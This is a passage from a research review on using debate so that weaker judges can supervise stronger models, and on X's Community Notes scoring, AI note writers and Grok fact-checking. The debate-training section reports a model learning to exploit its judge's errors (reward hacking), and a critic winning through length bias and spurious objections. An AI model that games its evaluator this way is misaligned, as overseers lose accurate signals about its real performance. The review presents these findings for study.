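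*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a partial explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments on code and logic problems with known answers, one model proposed a solution, another criticised or endorsed it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mostly by stopping the judge from approving wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

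### Whether the two studies conflict

The studies found largely similar results for human judges. People became more accurate after a debate and slightly less accurate after hearing from a single adviser, although the subjects and debaters differed between the studies. The larger headline gain in Carro and colleagues' study came from people who knew less to begin with.

The results for models look contradictory mostly because the studies make different comparisons. Rahman and colleagues mainly compare a model's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy after hearing a single adviser, while Carro and colleagues compare its accuracy before and after a debate. A model could be more accurate after a debate than after hearing a misleading adviser, yet no more accurate than it was at first. The personas and assigned beliefs also differ. A persona listed a person's general views on the pandemic,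 which often left the answer to a specific claim open, whereas an assigned false belief pointed directly to the wrong statement.

The one real difference between the studies is that every model judge in Rahman and colleagues' study did better with debate than with a single adviser, while Claude Sonnet 4, the only model Carro and colleagues tested with both, did not do significantly better with either.

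Neither study tests the hardest case for preference training, in which strong political or medical convictions lead most raters to the same wrong answer. Rahman and colleagues' participants had strong beliefs, but these barely affected their accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' study, false beliefs did affect accuracy, but they were about subjects the participants had little reason to care about.

### Training on judgements made after a debate

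Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues trained a model on the judgements they measured. Other researchers have trained models with debate, but the judges were also models.

*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) added debate to the weak-to-strong experiments. The small teacher received arguments from the strong model's debates as extra context, and the strong model it taught then did better on OpenAI's language benchmarks. Combining several small models made the labels more reliable, especially when the models read different debates, presumably because they then shared fewer errors.

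In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate throughout training. A variant of Gemini 2.5 Flash solved maths problems and earned a reward when a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its answer correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers knew the correct answers but did not use them in either version.

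| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The judge could solve only 66.7% of these problems itself, so the trained model became better at them than its judge even without debate. Measured from the judge's own accuracy, the PGR was about 0.56 without debate and 0.76 with it. (Kenton and colleagues' figure of 45% measures the gain from the version without debate.)

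The difference grew as training went on. Without debate, the model learnt to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. The later difference matters more than the 2-point difference at the peak, because a developer without ground truth would not know when to stop training.

Debate did not protect the judge from manipulation. In early runs the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. The researchers had to limit criticisms to 50–150 words, which also kept the critic from explaining some points properly. They cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate training made solutions more accurate but also taught the critic to win with spurious objections.

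Training can also make debates more informative for the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that model judges answered questions about long texts more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win. Training single advisers to persuade the judge did not improve accuracy.

These training experiments used maths, reading and standard language benchmarks, where the judge can often check an argument for flaws. On a contested claim, the judge may instead have to decide which of two cited sources to believe. To find out whether debate helps with contested claims, researchers could train one model on people's judgements before a debate and another on the same people's judgements after it, then test both models on new claims with known answers.

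## Field evidence from Community Notes

In Community Notes, a system on the social media platform X, volunteers write short notes, usually with a link to a source, on posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers, including people who disagree about politics, rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. According to X, a note appears publicly under the post if "enough contributors from different points of view" rate it helpful.

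AI systems have also written notes since 2025, and X's team has trained some of its models on the ratings. The platform therefore shows what models can learn from partisan raters, although the ratings measure whether people accept a note, not whether it is true.

### How the scoring works

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original scoring method, which they designed at Twitter, as X was then called. It counts a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful rating as 0, and predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

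$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is an overall mean, $i_u$ is the rater's leniency, $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. If the two viewpoints have the same sign, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. The algorithm finds the values that best fit all the ratings, without any data on who is on the left or right, so the viewpoints come from who tends to agree with whom. In practice, they match political leaning closely.

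A note's score is $i_n$, the part of its popularity that leniency and viewpoint don't explain. Suppose the overall mean is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient, and viewpoint is −1 for everyone on the left and 1 for everyone on the right.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing raters who find it helpful | 16 of 16 | 3 of 4 |
| Right-wing raters who find it helpful | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| All raters who find it helpful | 16 of 20 (80%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
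| Note's viewpoint | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note's score | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Note A has more supporters and a higher approval rate, so it would win a plain vote. But the algorithm attributes much of that support to the raters' viewpoint. Note A's predicted rating is 0.3 + 0.2 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 from a left-wing rater and 0.3 + 0.2 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 from a right-wing rater. In the 2022 version, a note needed a score of at least 0.40 to appear, so X would show only note B.

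When raters form two equally opposed camps, a note's score is the average of the two camps' approval rates minus the overall mean. Once everyone in one camp approves of a note, more supporters from that camp can't raise its score.

The real calculation also penalises large values of each number. The penalty is five times as heavy for a note's helpfulness as for its viewpoint, so the algorithm tends to explain ratings by viewpoint first. In this example, the penalties would lower note B's score only to 0.44.

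The algorithm then gives notes provisional labels and removes raters who matched those labels less than 66% of the time or whose own notes did badly. This removed about half of the raters in the 2022 data. Like Dawid and Skene's loop, this step can count against people who were right when most others were wrong.

### What the scoring assumes

The method reduces partisan error without ground truth, much as researchers did in laboratory studies by balancing crowds between the parties. It works best when raters' errors follow the viewpoint axis and the two sides err in opposite directions by similar amounts.

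Suppose an accurate note deserves 75% approval from both the left and the right. If 95% of the left and 55% of the right approve, the errors cancel and the score is still 0.45. If 75% of the left but only 35% of the right approve, the average falls to 55% and the score to 0.25, so X doesn't show the note. The algorithm can't distinguish the right rejecting a fact it dislikes from the right spotting left-wing spin.

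The method cannot correct an error that both camps share. If everyone in both camps accepts a false note, it scores 0.70, the highest score possible in this example. Errors that follow some other division, such as age or nationality, can also affect the score. Wojcik and colleagues used a single axis because a second one barely improved predictions. That is a reasonable way to choose a model of ratings, but the remaining errors could still matter.

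Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users in 2021 to compare their new algorithm with a plain vote. People who saw notes chosen by the algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes that had won at least 84% of the vote, the reduction was 22%, the same as for all the notes tested. Republicans also rated the algorithm's choices about 10 points more helpful than the alternatives, and Democrats rated them about 3 points more helpful.

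The team used this survey to choose its algorithm, so the 41% may be partly luck. In a 2022 survey, which included notes that scored too low to appear, the reduction was 26%. Both figures measure persuasion, and a convincing false note could also make people less likely to agree with a post.

### A field test of model-written notes

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence. GPT-5-mini then decided whether a post needed a note and wrote one if it did. It wrote no note for 29% of posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead people, and for another 7% because it lacked evidence.

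The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. The study used 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. X labelled the model's notes as AI-written, so raters could tell them apart from the human-written notes.

| Raters' viewpoint | Model notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful | Model's lead in rating, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% | 9.5 points |
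| Centre | 89.6% | 76.8% | 9.8 points |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% | 1.2 points |

The last column allows for differences between individual raters and between notes, and counts "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 out of 1. On the right, this adjustment removes most of the model's lead.

Li and Bakker's main analysis places raters on a continuous scale, with negative viewpoints $f$ on the left. The model's lead is

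$$0.104 - 0.087f - 0.190f^2$$

The formula predicts that the model's notes have an advantage of about 10 points at the centre and at a viewpoint of −0.5, but only about 1 point at 0.5. Beyond about 0.55, it predicts that raters prefer the human notes. A simple curve like this may fit badly at the extremes, but these predictions are a reason to be cautious about the paper's claim that the model's notes did better across the political spectrum.

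The advantage was also smaller when the same person rated a model's note and a human's note on the same post. In 71.0% of these comparisons, the person gave both the same rating. They preferred the model's note in 15.8% and the human's in 13.2%. Reading one note may have influenced how people rated the other.

### Why fewer of the model's notes appeared

13.1% of the model's notes were shown publicly, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this to timing. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note immediately. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median human note received 51 ratings, and the median model note received 22. Fewer ratings tend to lower a note's score because the penalty stays the same while there is less evidence to outweigh it.

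For a fairer comparison, the scoring algorithm was run again using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes on 663 posts. The model's notes scored 0.21 on average and the human notes 0.18, a statistically significant difference. With so few ratings, only 2.4% of the model's notes and 1.9% of the human notes would have appeared, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

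Other checks suggest that the two kinds of note were about equally likely to appear under similar conditions:

- Among notes with at least 30 ratings, 27.9% of the model's and 27.0% of the human notes appeared.
- Among notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, the figures were 21.6% and 22.8%.

Timing therefore plausibly explains why fewer of the model's notes appeared, but these checks don't show that an earlier start would have reversed the result.

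Raters could also tick reasons for their ratings. They credited the model's notes with good sources more often than human notes (58.2% compared with 51.2%) and, when they had criticisms, called them argumentative or biased less often (15.4% compared with 22.3%). When raters judged a note less than fully helpful, they marked it as incorrect about equally often for both kinds of note (24.0% for the model's and 22.6% for the human ones). The model's notes received fewer such ratings overall, so the similar percentages don't mean that the two kinds were equally accurate, but the model's clearest advantages were in sourcing and tone. The model also wrote more notes that critics considered unnecessary, often because it had taken a joke literally.

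### Training models to satisfy the raters

Li and Bakker's writer used a quality filter that X had trained on ratings, but they did not train the writer itself on ratings. An earlier system, Supernotes, relied on ratings more directly. It combined several notes that people had proposed for a post into one, using raters' past votes to find a version with wider appeal. Its developers tested it on recruited participants, not on X.

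X's own team goes further. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe a system called the Community Writer, which works as follows:

1. A model trained on past outcomes predicts which posts are likely to receive a note that raters find helpful.
2. Two versions of Grok, X's AI model, each draft up to three notes. One version has had extra training on Community Notes data.
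3. A smaller model trained on ratings picks the best draft from each version. Other models then reject notes that seem unlikely to succeed.
4. After publication, another model watches the ratings and deletes notes that are unlikely to reach public display.

In November 2025, AI systems wrote about 10% of notes, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). In June 2026, the Community Writer alone wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those displayed publicly, while using only 22% of the ratings. Its notes therefore reached public display at a higher rate than all other notes taken together. Some of this advantage comes from choosing promising posts and deleting failing notes, so the higher rate doesn't show how much better the writing was.

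A model can evidently learn to write notes that people with different views accept, but the system rewards acceptance at every step. Picking the best of several drafts is best-of-N selection, which can amplify a shared bias in a reward model. X also lets an AI writer publish up to 50 notes a day if its success rate is 10%, and up to 500 if it is 20%. A writer that often corrects claims one side refuses to give up will be allowed fewer notes, even if its corrections are right.

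Renée DiResta built an AI note writer for the 2026 US midterm elections. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, she reports that an accurate, neutrally worded correction could still fail to win enough support from raters.

### Grok as a fact-checker

X users can also reply to a post and ask Grok whether it is true, and Grok posts its answer publicly. *@Grok Is This True?*, an analysis of such requests from February to September 2025, compared answers from Grok and Perplexity, a rival assistant, with professional fact-checkers' ratings of 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. The two assistants gave the same rating to only 52.6% of the posts that both checked, and on 13.6% one called the post true and the other called it false.

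*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a later version of this research that used 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). By this measure, Grok-3 was much like another fact-checker, though it could still have been more or less accurate than they were.

Assistants may do worse on breaking news, and DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes such a case. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that better evidence can help, based on a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated.

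People's reactions to a fact-check also depend on its source. In a survey experiment in *@Grok Is This True?*, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew that Grok had written them. Knowing that Perplexity had written a fact-check did not have this effect. An accurate note could similarly lose support because of its source.

### Whether agreement across viewpoints tracks accuracy

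*COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025) presents a dataset of notes and warns that the community can favour popularity over truth. Supporters of the system can reply that a false note will rarely satisfy people who usually disagree with each other, because one side will have a motive to find the mistake.

The most direct evidence for this reply is a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines. According to Miller and colleagues, it found that 97% of the notes examined were entirely accurate. This is impressive for a divisive subject, but note writers have plenty of published research on vaccines to cite. The figure alone also doesn't show that the scoring selects accurate notes, because the rejected notes might be just as accurate.

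Wack and Warren's data allow a broader but weaker test. They examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about in January and February 2026 and compared Grok's verdicts with the notes on those posts. The table covers the 19,042 posts that Grok called true or false.

| | Posts Grok called true | Posts Grok called false |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wrote a note calling the post misleading | 10.0% | 25.4% |
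| If so, X displayed such a note | 15.5% | 27.5% |
| X displayed a note, as a share of all posts | 1.6% | 7.0% |

Writers were more likely to criticise posts that Grok called false. The ratings then made a further difference, since X was 1.8 times as likely to display a written note if it was on one of those posts. We would expect this if agreement across viewpoints tracks accuracy. About a fifth of the posts with displayed notes in this comparison were ones Grok had called true, but 37% of those notes added context or disputed a detail without rejecting the main claim.

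Grok is an imperfect standard for judging the notes, and its verdicts were not independent of them. It usually answered within about a minute, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, so writers and raters could have read its answer first. In Li and Bakker's data, 2.6% of human notes linked to Grok. Grok and the raters could also have relied on the same mistaken web page.

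Sometimes the ratings do stop a false note. CJR describes a proposed note that wrongly claimed a video of a 2025 protest in Boston was from 2017. The note never won approval, but screenshots of it spread anyway.

Community Notes' most visible failure is leaving false posts uncorrected. NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the posts it had identified as making false claims about the 2026 midterms carried no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*. The article doesn't separate posts that nobody wrote a note on from posts whose notes failed to win support. Only posts in the second group would show that the raters or the scoring had blocked a correction.

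Coverage is also low outside elections, and notes can be slow. X displayed notes on 3.3% of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, and 84.4% had no proposed note. *Asking Grok* (2026) found that only 7,745 of the 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about also received attention from Community Notes. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites research which found that only 11% of notes were displayed publicly and that reaching the required agreement took 15.5 hours on average.

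X's rules also prevent the public from seeing notes that confirm a post is accurate. The posts in Wack and Warren's sample received 2,981 such notes. Raters called them helpful 60.6% of the time, versus 50.0% for notes that called a post misleading, yet X displayed none of them. Grok rated about half of the posts true when it gave a clear verdict, so users often doubt accurate information. Training a model only on displayed notes would give it many examples of successful corrections but none of successful confirmations.
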